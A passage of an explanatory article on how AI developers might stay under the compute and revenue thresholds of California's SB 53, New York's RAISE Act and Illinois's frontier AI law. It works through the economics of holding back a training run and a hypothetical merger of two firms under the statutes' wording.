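# Threshold gaming in AI regulation: how merging firms can stay under compute or revenue limits

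## How AI laws use size thresholds, and why a firm might stay below one

Threshold gaming is the practice of arranging a firm's size, deals or training runs to stay below a legal line, mainly to avoid the duties that apply above it. Regulators of mergers, banks and employers have dealt with it for decades, but it is a newer question in artificial intelligence. Since 2023 governments have written rules aimed only at the developers of the most capable AI models, identifying them mostly by how much computing they used to train a model and how much revenue the company takes in each year. California, New York and Illinois have settled on the same thresholds for both. There is little proof that any AI developer has shrunk a model or shaped a deal to stay under them, but developers do have an incentive to, and simple arithmetic can show roughly when it would matter.

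### Training runs, FLOP, and the case for counting them

Each AI model these laws cover is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of chips process text and other data, adjusting the weights to improve the model's predictions. The first phase, pre-training, builds general knowledge. Developers then add fine-tuning (more training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs).

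Compute thresholds measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares this total to the distance a car travels and operations per second to the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis of California's bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, at one point defines FLOP as operations "per second", which would turn a limit on the size of a run into a limit on the speed of a machine. The state laws use a total of 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 20,000 such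 chips running together without a pause would take about two months.

Training computation (compute) matters to legislators because models trained with more of it tend to be better. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and the number of weights grow together. Its practical abilities also improve, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds several practical reasons. A developer can estimate the compute of a run before starting it, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high enough threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

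The same article acknowledges that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It cites estimates that these gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. It recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado goes further and argues that the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis. She points out that developers can distil a large model into a small one, and that newer reasoning models use much of their compute to answer questions after training has ended. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules.

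Revenue, unlike compute, measures whether a company can afford heavy duties, and the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mention the wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened on frontier models had advised against thresholds of this type. It argued that small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models, and that a company-wide figure can also cover a large firm from another industry that is only trying out AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that passage when they asked the legislature to change the bill. The objection is a good one if revenue decides which models are dangerous, but it is much weaker against the states' laws, which ended up using revenue only to decide how much paperwork a developer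 owes once it has passed the compute threshold.

### The definitions the three states share

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the legislature then rewrote it to match California. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. In all three states the scheme rests on four definitions:

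- A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model, which a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars of gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.
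- An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a firm that wants to stay under 10^26 has to stop pre-training early enough to leave room for that later work. This is stricter than the usual practice among people who estimate training compute, who tend to count only the final pre-training run. A developer qualifies as soon as it begins a run of that size, so it cannot wait to see how the model turns out. The California and New York laws also use the phrase "has trained", which on a plain reading means that a company that crosses the threshold once remains a frontier developer permanently, even if its next model is smaller.

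A developer whose revenue passes 500 million dollars in the spring becomes a large frontier developer only on the following 1 January. The definition does not limit revenue to income from AI, so if a retailer controlled a company with a frontier model, all of the retailer's sales would count.

These values came out of bargaining. California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Newsom vetoed it, partly on the ground that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Earlier drafts of SB 53 set the revenue threshold for large developers at 100 million dollars. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in September 2025 raised it to 500 million to meet opponents' concerns, cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million, and removed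 a requirement for independent audits from 2030. New York made similar changes a few months later. The National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the original act applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on compute for frontier models, with penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for repeats. The amended act has no spending minimum, and its penalties are a tenth as large.

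The European Union's threshold for its strictest tier of model rules is 10^25 training operations, one-tenth of the states' 10^26, which a draft federal bill in the United States would adopt.

Few models were close to the states' threshold when legislators first used it. Maldonado names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to pass it, and cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A growing number of developers will therefore have to decide whether to stay below it.

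### What a developer owes on each side

Every frontier developer must meet the basic duties, whatever its revenue. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer may include this in the system card or model card that companies commonly publish anyway. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury, to a state office. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. California and Illinois also forbid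 retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns.

Above 500 million dollars the list gets much longer. A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, among them how it judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, how it secures the weights against theft and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model;
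- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- add to each transparency report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it arranges another schedule.

The states differ at the edges, and those edges are where much of the cost may lie.

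| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Ownership disclosure and a share of the state's running costs | No | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for large frontier developers |
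| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The Illinois ownership disclosure comes from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the penalties and the audit date in the signed law. Under the engrossed text, a firm that newly qualifies in Illinois after 2028 would have 90 days before the audit duty starts.

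Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, the attorney general may seek the million-dollar penalties where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish, report or comply. The engrossed Illinois text has the same limit, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mentions only large frontier developers in its account of California's penalties. A company with a frontier model and 400 million dollars of revenue thus owes the basic duties but falls outside the main penalty clause for breaching them, though in California the employees whom the law protects can still sue over retaliation. Crossing the 500-million-dollar revenue threshold moves a firm from light duties with weak enforcement to heavy duties with fines, which gives it a reason to stay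 below.

### The price of crossing

The duties described above all take effect at once, which gives a firm a reason to stay just below the threshold, whereas a tax that rises gently with size gives it little reason to stop at any particular point. A developer whose run takes 0.99 × 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws. If the run takes 1.01 × 10^26 and the developer's revenue is already above 500 million dollars, it must meet every requirement, including the framework and the quarterly summaries, even though the two models would be practically identical. The cost of crossing the threshold is a fixed sum, and the developer incurs it as soon as it begins the larger run.

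The California Department of Technology must review the three size definitions every year, with a first report due by 1 January 2027. The statute directs it to favour definitions that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered. This is fair to developers, who need to plan, but it also makes the thresholds easier to exploit, because a firm can know exactly how to stay below them.

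Would it want to? A small model helps. Let C be the size of a training run in FLOP and p the price of one FLOP, so that the run costs pC. Let the value of the run to the firm be a ln C, where a is a sum of money that expresses how much the firm values scale and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: each doubling of the run adds the same amount of value, a ln 2, however big the run already is. The firm's payoff is then

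a ln C − pC.

Without regulation, the firm enlarges the training run until the last FLOP adds as much value as it costs. This happens when a/C = p, so the firm's preferred run size is a/p and its preferred budget is a.

Now put a legal line at L operations. Write K = pL for the cost of a run exactly at the line, and r for the firm's preferred run divided by the line, so that r = 1.5 means the firm wants a run half as large again as the line. Since the preferred budget is a, it follows that a = rK. The payoff from the preferred run, whose size is rL, is rK ln(rL) − rK. The payoff from stopping at the line is rK ln L − K. Subtract the second from the first and the terms in ln L cancel, which leaves the loss from stopping at the line:

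K(r ln r − r + 1).

The firm holds back when the cost of complying is greater than this loss. (If r is 1 or less, the firm never wanted to cross and the law changes nothing.)

Suppose K is $100 million. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million. Legislators chose that figure as a floor, and it doesn't measure what a run of that size costs today, so the results below are illustrations.

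| Preferred run ÷ line (r) | Preferred budget | Loss from stopping at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $110 million | $0.5 million |
| 1.2 | $120 million | $1.9 million |
| 1.5 | $150 million | $10.8 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $38.6 million |

In the third row, the firm wanted to spend 150 million dollars on compute but spends 100 million. It saves 50 million but gives up 150 × ln 1.5, or about 60.8 million, in value, for a net loss of 10.8 million.

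A firm that would prefer to go slightly over the line loses little by stopping at it. Close to the line the loss is roughly K(r − 1)²/2, so it grows with the square of the overshoot, and a firm that wanted to go 10 per cent over loses only half a million dollars by stopping. The full cost of compliance, however, applies as soon as a firm crosses the line. If compliance cost 1 million dollars, a firm would stop at the line whenever its preferred run was less than about 1.14 times the line; at 10 million dollars, it would stop for anything under about 1.48 times. If firms behaved this way, runs would pile up just below 10^26, with an empty stretch just above it. Economists call such a pile-up bunching and look for it as a sign of avoidance.

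The Assembly committee's long analysis of SB 53 does not estimate the cost of compliance. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already follow. For a company in that position, the extra cost is mostly legal review and reporting. That is probably small compared with a training budget, so the company would have reason to shrink only those training runs that were slightly above the threshold. A company with no safety framework, no habit of publishing system cards and an Illinois audit ahead of it would face higher costs. The trade groups that wanted SB 53 changed objected to a million-dollar fine for what might be a paperwork error, but they did not estimate the cost of the paperwork.

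Instead of shrinking its training run or complying, a firm can cross the threshold and neglect a duty. California caps fines at 1 million dollars per violation, so a firm that cared only about money might well prefer a fine to training a model worth 10 million dollars less. This is a poor strategy, because violations can accumulate and publicly defying a safety law would do a developer more harm with customers and legislators than the fine would. Still, low penalties weaken both the motive for staying under the threshold and the motive for obeying the law above it.

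The logarithm is an assumption that makes value rise smoothly, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes abilities that seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale, such as arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3 at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP (other researchers attribute such jumps to how abilities are measured). A firm that expected a jump just past the threshold would lose far more by stopping below it than the table shows. The model also covers only one training run, while the duties recur every year and, in California and New York, the regulated status appears to last. This raises the cost of crossing the threshold and widens the range in which a firm would hold back.

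Growth in training compute gives firms a strong reason to cross the threshold. The same article reports that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a firm that wanted a training run right at the threshold this year would want one about four times as large next year. At r = 4, the loss from stopping at the threshold is about 255 million dollars on the same assumptions, far more than any plausible compliance bill. Leading laboratories growing this fast might stay under 10^26 for a model or two but would have no reason to remain there. Staying below makes most sense for a company whose compute needs level off slightly above the threshold.

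Staying below the compute threshold also makes most sense for a company that already has high revenue. A start-up with 50 million dollars of revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations only has to publish a short transparency report and report incidents, which is hardly worth shrinking a model to avoid. A developer that has already crossed the compute threshold, with revenue a little under 500 million dollars, cannot undo its training run. It can still stay below the revenue threshold, but merging with another company could put it over immediately.

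## Two firms below the thresholds merge: a worked example under California's law

Firms A and B are hypothetical. There is no record of two AI companies merging in this way while keeping a model below a legal threshold, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of such a merger under California's SB 53. The law-firm guides deal with one company at a time. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) come closest in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, where they ask how a regulator should count a model that one company builds from two others' models. The results here therefore rest on the wording of the statute, ordinary accounting and the model of holding back, a ln C − pC, with the same assumed price of 100 million dollars for a run exactly at the threshold.

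Firm A takes in $300 million a year and firm B $280 million, and both revenues are constant. Each has trained one general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the size it prefers. A buys all of B's shares, and the deal closes on 15 July 2027. From that day A controls B, so the two are affiliates.

### Revenues add up and compute does not

SB 53's revenue test covers a frontier developer "together with its affiliates", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). After the merger, A's 300 million dollars and B's 280 million total 580 million, which is over the threshold. The compute test has no equivalent wording and applies to one model at a time. A's and B's models each took 8 × 10^25 operations, and nothing in the statute calls for adding the two figures.

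Only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer, so the merged firm has no obligations under the law, whatever its revenue. It could train ten more models using 9.9 × 10^25 operations each, nearly 10^27 in total, and still have none. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, also has a company list its foundation models and estimate their cumulative compute before it looks at revenue. "Cumulative" means the sum over the stages of one model's training. Adding up the compute of every model on the list would give the wrong result for this merger.

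### Training A's model further

Suppose the merged firm keeps A's model and trains it with another 3 × 10^25 operations so that it can also serve B's customers. Later training counts towards a model's total, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the firm has a frontier model.

The definition of a frontier developer also covers a person who "intends to use" that much compute, so a firm that always planned to finish above the threshold is covered even if it trains in stages. A firm that adds 2 × 10^25 operations, stops, and decides only months later to add more was not covered in the meantime. The attorney general would need the firm's internal plans to tell the two cases apart.

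California's law counts fine-tuning compute from the first operation, which is stricter than earlier rules. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, because they estimate that it measurably improves general performance at about that point. The extra training in the example is 37.5 per cent of the original run, so it would count under their rule too.

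Because the law counts compute per model, the firm could still stay under the threshold by dividing the 3 × 10^25 operations between two versions of A's model, one tuned for A's customers and one for B's. Each version would then have 9.5 × 10^25 operations, 8 × 10^25 from the original run and 1.5 × 10^25 of its own, so neither would be a frontier model. If the firm had used the same compute on a single version, that version would have crossed the threshold.

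It could also divide the work between the two companies, since A and B are still separate legal persons after a share purchase. If A trained the original model and B does the extra 3 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold on it, and neither company has. The definitions count affiliates' revenue but not their compute. I would not expect this argument to survive in court. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and a group that split one training run between two subsidiaries would have trouble explaining why. Still, the text leaves this gap open, and California's chapter doesn't define "person". New York's amended RAISE Act avoids the gap by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

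### Combining the two models

The merged firm owns two sets of weights and may want to combine them into one model. If the two networks have the same shape, the simplest way is to replace each pair of matching weights with its mean. This takes about two operations per weight, or around 2 × 10^12 operations for a model with a trillion weights, a negligible amount compared with a training run.

Whether B's 8 × 10^25 operations then count depends on whether the combined model can have more than one original training run. The statute adds the compute for "the original training run" to the compute for any modifications the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". If A's model is the preceding one and blending in B's weights is the modification, only the compute used for averaging is added, and the total stays at about 8 × 10^25. If both runs count as original training runs, the total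 is 1.6 × 10^26. The singular wording fits the lower figure better, but the higher figure better fits the law's purpose, since the combined model has absorbed the results of both runs.

Appenzeller and Perault raise nearly the same question about cost thresholds. In their example, a developer builds an image generator out of two models from two other companies. They ask whether regulators would add all three training costs, and how the developer would get the other companies' figures. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and wants lighter duties for them, and they use the example to argue for revenue thresholds alone. A merger raises the same legal question about adding training costs, but getting the figures is less of a problem because the merged firm has both firms' training records.

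This case may not come up often, because averaging two networks that different teams trained from scratch usually gives a bad result. A weight in one network plays a different role from the matching weight in the other. The firm would need a lot of further training to repair the averaged model. That training counts toward the threshold, and on the lower figure the firm has room for only 2 × 10^25 more operations.

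Two other methods look more practical. One is to run both models behind a single product, with a small "judge" model that picks the better answer. The two remain separate models, each with its own compute count. A regulator might reply that SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to cover the whole combination. But the threshold depends on how a model "was trained", and nobody trained the combination as a whole.

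The merged firm could instead use both models as teachers. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which gives the new model much of the old one's ability with less compute. If the merged firm trains a new model with 10^26 operations and uses A's and B's models as its teachers, training all three takes 2.6 × 10^26 operations, but only the new model's own run counts toward its total, since nobody has modified either teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models this way can cut compute by up to about tenfold, and they recommend that regulators take it into account when they apply thresholds. They note that neither the executive order nor the EU's AI Act resolves the case in which the teacher is itself below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't resolve it either.

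### What stopping at the line costs the merged firm

Before the merger the compute threshold made no difference to A or B. Each wanted a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, so each had a preferred budget of 80 million dollars at the assumed price. A model that serves both sets of customers is worth the sum of what it was worth to each firm, so in millions of dollars its value is 160 ln C, and the preferred budget doubles to 160 million. The preferred run doubles too, to 1.6 × 10^26. That makes r, the preferred run divided by the line, equal to 1.6, and the loss from stopping at the line is

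100 × (1.6 ln 1.6 − 1.6 + 1) ≈ 15.2 million dollars.

The merger has created a reason to cross. It has also made crossing more expensive. Imagine that A alone, with 300 million dollars of revenue, had wanted a run of 1.6 × 10^26. It would have taken on only the basic duties. If those cost 1 million dollars, A would weigh that against a loss of 15.2 million and cross without much thought. The merged firm has to weigh the same 15.2 million against the full duties, because its revenue is already past the other threshold. (In the first year and a half after closing this depends on how one counts B's past revenue, which I come to below. From January 2029 it doesn't.)

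So a merger can change whether a firm trains above the 10^26 line, even when the model it wants stays the same. If the basic duties cost 1 million dollars and the full duties cost 20 million, both invented figures, a stand-alone firm with revenue below 500 million dollars would train above the line whenever its preferred run was more than about 1.14 times that size. The merged firm would do so only if its preferred run was more than about 1.7 times the line. If the preferred run fell between those two sizes, the smaller firm would train the model as planned, while the merged firm would cut it down to 10^26 operations.

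A compliance cost of 20 million dollars is probably unrealistic for many companies. The 15.2 million dollars lost by staying under the threshold would pay for about fifty years of one compliance officer's time at 300,000 dollars a year, and a quarterly summary and a published framework should not need that much. On these numbers, I expect the merged firm to cross the threshold. Staying under is more tempting when the merged firm's preferred run is only slightly over the threshold. Two firms that each wanted a run of 5.5 × 10^25 operations would want 1.1 × 10^26 together, and stopping at the threshold would cost them half a million dollars.

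The same arithmetic applies if the firm continues training A's model instead of starting again, provided that an operation adds as much in a later run as in the original. Adding 3 × 10^25 operations costs 30 million dollars and adds about 51 million in value. Adding 2 × 10^25, which stops exactly at the threshold, costs 20 million and adds about 35.7 million. Choosing the smaller extension reduces the firm's net gain by only about 5.3 million dollars.

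It can also stay below by keeping two models, one for each set of customers. Here is how the choices compare when both old models are due for replacement:

| Choice | Compute bill | Payoff compared with two separate models | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of 8 × 10^25 | $160 million | – | No |
| One shared model, stopped at 10^26 | $100 million | +$95.7 million | No |
| One shared model of 1.6 × 10^26 | $160 million | +$110.9 million, less the cost of compliance | Yes |

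The firm can legally train two separate models, but it then pays for the same general knowledge twice. The table shows that this wastes 95.7 million dollars compared with a shared model that is also under the threshold. No firm would do that to avoid paperwork. A firm would train separate models if its two products had little in common, such as a coding assistant and a voice translator, but then a shared model would not be worth 160 ln C.

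Right after closing, though, keeping both models makes sense because A and B have already paid for them. A new shared model of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would cost $160 million but add only $110.9 million in value, so the merged firm would wait for the next generation. An outsider in late 2027 would see a company with $580 million in revenue running two models, each at four-fifths of the threshold, and might well suspect avoidance, even though in this example the firm would do the same without any regulation.

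### If A has already crossed the compute threshold

If A's model had instead taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, A would have been a frontier developer before the deal, with only basic duties. The merger would bring the annual revenue of A and its affiliates to 580 million dollars, and the only open question would be when the full duties begin.

The revenue test uses "the preceding calendar year", which on 15 July 2027 is 2026, before A and B were affiliates. This can be read in two ways. The backdated reading adds up the 2026 revenue of the companies that are affiliates now, which gives 580 million and starts the full duties on the day of closing. The from-closing reading counts B's revenue only from the day B became an affiliate. The 2026 figure is then A's 300 million, and the 2027 figure is 428 million, which is A's 300 million plus about 128 million from five and a half months of B's sales.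 Both are under the threshold. Revenue first reaches 580 million in 2028, so under this reading the full duties start on 1 January 2029.

| Deal and reading | Revenue that counts from 15 July 2027 | Revenue that counts in 2028 | Revenue that counts in 2029 | Full duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase, backdated reading | $580 million | $580 million | $580 million | 15 July 2027 |
| Share purchase, from-closing reading | $300 million | $428 million | $580 million | 1 January 2029 |
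| Asset purchase | $300 million | $428 million | $580 million | 1 January 2029 |

The gap between the two readings is seventeen and a half months. (A compromise is possible, in which the law tests a company's status once, on each 1 January, with the affiliates it has on that date and their revenue for the whole year before. That would put the start at 1 January 2028.)

The wording leans towards the backdated reading. SB 53 defines an affiliate in the present tense, as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, and doesn't limit the revenue to the period of control. When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it also has to make sure that "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A group with annual revenue of 580 million dollars is as well resourced the day after closing as it will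 be in 2029.

Accounting practice, however, supports the later date. When one company buys another, its consolidated accounts include the target's revenue only from the closing date. A's audited figure for 2027 would therefore be 428 million dollars, and a finance department asked for last year's revenue would give that number. Nelson Mullins, a law firm, tells companies to check their "consolidated gross revenue (including affiliates)" for the prior year, and *From Transparency to Oversight*, a note from the law firm Kilpatrick, describes California's test as a consolidated revenue threshold. Neither law firm mentions mergers, so I wouldn't treat the word "consolidated" as a considered opinion on them, but it does show how easily a careful reader can arrive at the later date.

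Other laws settle this explicitly. The Small Business Administration (2022), the federal agency that decides which companies count as small for government contracts, uses average receipts over five years. If a company has acquired an affiliate, the agency's rule includes the affiliate's receipts for the entire period, "not just the period after the affiliation arose". It also excludes a former affiliate's receipts for the entire period. This is the backdated reading, and in the example it would let A shed the full duties as quickly as it gained them, by selling B again. SB 53 has no such provision. One could argue that California's legislators would have written one if they had wanted the same result, or that they thought the point too obvious to state. The federal rule isn't binding on anyone interpreting SB 53, but it shows that the backdated reading is an ordinary way to measure a company.

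On the from-closing reading, delaying the closing by two weeks in April 2027 could postpone the full duties by a year. B needs to contribute more than 200 million dollars in 2027 to take the group over the 500 million threshold, which at its rate of sales takes a little over 260 days. If the deal closes before the middle of April, the group's 2027 revenue exceeds the threshold and the full duties start in January 2028. If it closes in late April, they start in January 2029. I doubt that anyone would schedule a merger around this difference, since closing dates mostly depend on antitrust clearance and financing, but lawyers already choosing between two dates in the spring would notice it.

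On the backdated reading, A has no time to prepare after the deal. SB 53 contains no grace period for a developer that newly qualifies, so A would need its frontier AI framework written and published on 15 July. The longer transparency report is required only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so A's existing model would not need one. The framework, however, applies to all of A's frontier models, and the main penalty clause would cover A from the same day.

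A cautious buyer would have the framework ready at closing. Waiting would save A perhaps a year and a half of compliance costs but expose it to a lawsuit over when its obligations began, which is unsettled. The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is due six months before the hypothetical closing. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A look-back whose result depends on the reader's accounting method does badly on both criteria, so the report would be a natural place to recommend a fix, though the legislature would have to enact it.

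### Buying the company or buying its business

In a share purchase, A becomes the owner of B, which stays intact as a company. In an asset purchase, A buys what B owns, such as customer contracts, equipment and model weights, and usually takes on its staff. B keeps the cash and remains a separate legal entity.

That choice determines the date. After an asset purchase, B is not an affiliate of A as long as nobody controls both, so B's earlier revenue belongs to an unrelated company on either reading. A counts the sales it makes itself from 15 July onwards, which again gives 428 million dollars for 2027 and full duties from January 2029. The federal small-business rule draws the same distinction. A buyer that acquires a separable division of another company leaves out what the division earned before the sale, but a buyer that acquires a whole affiliate has to count its past receipts. To prevent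 abuse, the rule also says that a firm is not a separate business if a substantial part of its assets are those of a predecessor, and the predecessor's receipts then count. SB 53 has no such safeguard.

When companies choose between a sale of shares and a sale of assets, tax, old debts, and contracts that the seller cannot transfer without a customer's consent usually matter far more than a few million dollars in compliance costs. But if the other terms are evenly balanced, compliance costs could decide the choice, and since the choice is lawful and common, nobody could show why the companies made it.

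The direction of an asset purchase matters even more. Suppose B buys A's business, including the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The law covers whoever "has trained" such a model, which in this case is A. On a plain reading, B could therefore take in 580 million dollars a year, run a frontier model and have no obligations under SB 53, while A would remain a frontier developer even after selling its model and business.

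This would not last long in practice, because B will want to fine-tune the model. The modified version's compute total includes the original training run, so it is a frontier model from the first change. A lawyer could still argue that B has "used" only the compute of its own fine-tuning. Courts in other fields sometimes treat the buyer of a whole business as a continuation of the seller, and the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would help a judge who wanted to do so here. A full legal merger, in which one company absorbs the other and takes over its obligations, would make the lawyer's argument much weaker.

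### New York's abandoned cost test

New York's legislature considered transfers when it first passed the RAISE Act. The text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed that December, had no revenue test, affiliate provision or look-back. It applied to a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than 100 million dollars on compute "in aggregate in training frontier models". This wording seems to add A's spending to B's. At the assumed price, their original runs cost 80 million dollars each, so the combined 160 million would be well over the threshold.

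That text would not have covered the merged firm. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The aggregate test added up spending only across models that exceeded both thresholds. A's and B's models exceeded neither, so the merged firm's counted spending was zero.

The aggregate test did very little. By definition, an ordinary frontier model cost more than 100 million dollars to train, so a company that had trained one passed the test with that model alone. The test could matter only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. The act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than 5 million dollars. A company that trained such models at 20 million dollars each would have become a large developer with the sixth. A and B could have distilled their own models without the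 results being covered, because the act required the original model to exceed both thresholds, and theirs did not.

The cost figure was also an estimate. It covered only the final training run, at average published cloud prices on the day training began, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 per cent of the true cost of developing a model comes before that run, in data work, experiments and failed attempts, none of which counted. A developer near 100 million dollars would have estimated for itself which side of the threshold it was on, and cloud prices vary enough to leave some choice.

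Revenue played no part in the test, which is the important point for a merger. If A had trained its model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of 120 million dollars, it would have become a large developer the same day, with all the duties in the act, and buying B would have changed nothing. A merged firm planning a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would have faced the same duties as a stand-alone firm planning one. A spending test of this type gives a firm a reason to shrink a training run, but no reason to time or restructure a deal.

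The act's separate clause on transfers settles the question that SB 53 leaves open. If a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer. B would therefore have become the large developer if it had bought A's frontier model on those terms. A could have prevented this by keeping some small right, but it would then have stayed responsible for a model that B was running.

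Lawyers disagreed about what the clause covered. It comes right after the exemption for universities. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* presents it under the heading of that exemption but describes it as applying to any person who transfers a model. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, treats it as a limit on the exemption, so that a university loses its protection if it passes its rights to a company. The broad reading seems right to me because the clause refers to "a person" and not to a university, though it was an odd place for a general rule.

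In its analysis of 2 January 2026, Jones Walker expected the legislature to add California's $500 million revenue threshold while keeping the cost test and the coverage of distilled models. Under that combination, the merger would have mattered more than it does in California. Revenue would have decided whether the act applied at all, so the merger would have taken A's frontier model from no obligations under the act to all of them. The March 2026 rewrite went further and, as Maldonado notes, dropped both the cost test and the coverage of distilled models.

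New York's amendments also removed the transfer clause, leaving only a filing rule for transfers. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement, which lists its owners, whenever ownership of the frontier model changes hands. The state can then see who sold the model and who bought it, but the filing doesn't make the buyer a frontier developer. New York therefore now has the same gap as California for a buyer that trains no models.

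Counting spending by company would close some of these gaps but open another, because firms could stay under the limit by not merging. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, researchers propose that frontier rules should apply to a company because of what it does, for example because its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes some total. If the limit were 100 million dollars a year and A and B each spent 80 million on a training run in the same year, each would be under it alone. The merged firm would be over it at 160 million, however it divided the work between models or subsidiaries. Even if it kept two models or cut one back to 10^26 operations, the rules would still apply unless its total spending also fell.

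## What measured cases outside AI show: merger filings, bank size and French labour law

Firms A and B are invented, as are the compliance costs that determined whether they held back. Economists have measured how real companies behave near legal thresholds in three settings with enough companies to count: American mergers close to the price at which the parties must notify the government, American banks with close to $10 billion of assets, and French firms with close to 50 employees. Size is measured differently in each, so companies stay under the threshold in different ways. A buyer and a seller can quickly agree to take a million dollars off the price, a bank has to turn deposits away, and a French employer could for years understate its headcount on a tax form.

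### How to measure bunching

If a legal threshold had no effect on firms' choices, the number of firms would change smoothly with size. There would be slightly more firms with 49 employees than with 50, because smaller firms are more common, but no sudden drop. To look for avoidance, economists estimate this smooth curve from firms further from the threshold and compare it with the actual number of firms near it. Bunching appears as a surplus just below the threshold and a shortage just above it, because some firms that would otherwise be above the threshold stay below it.

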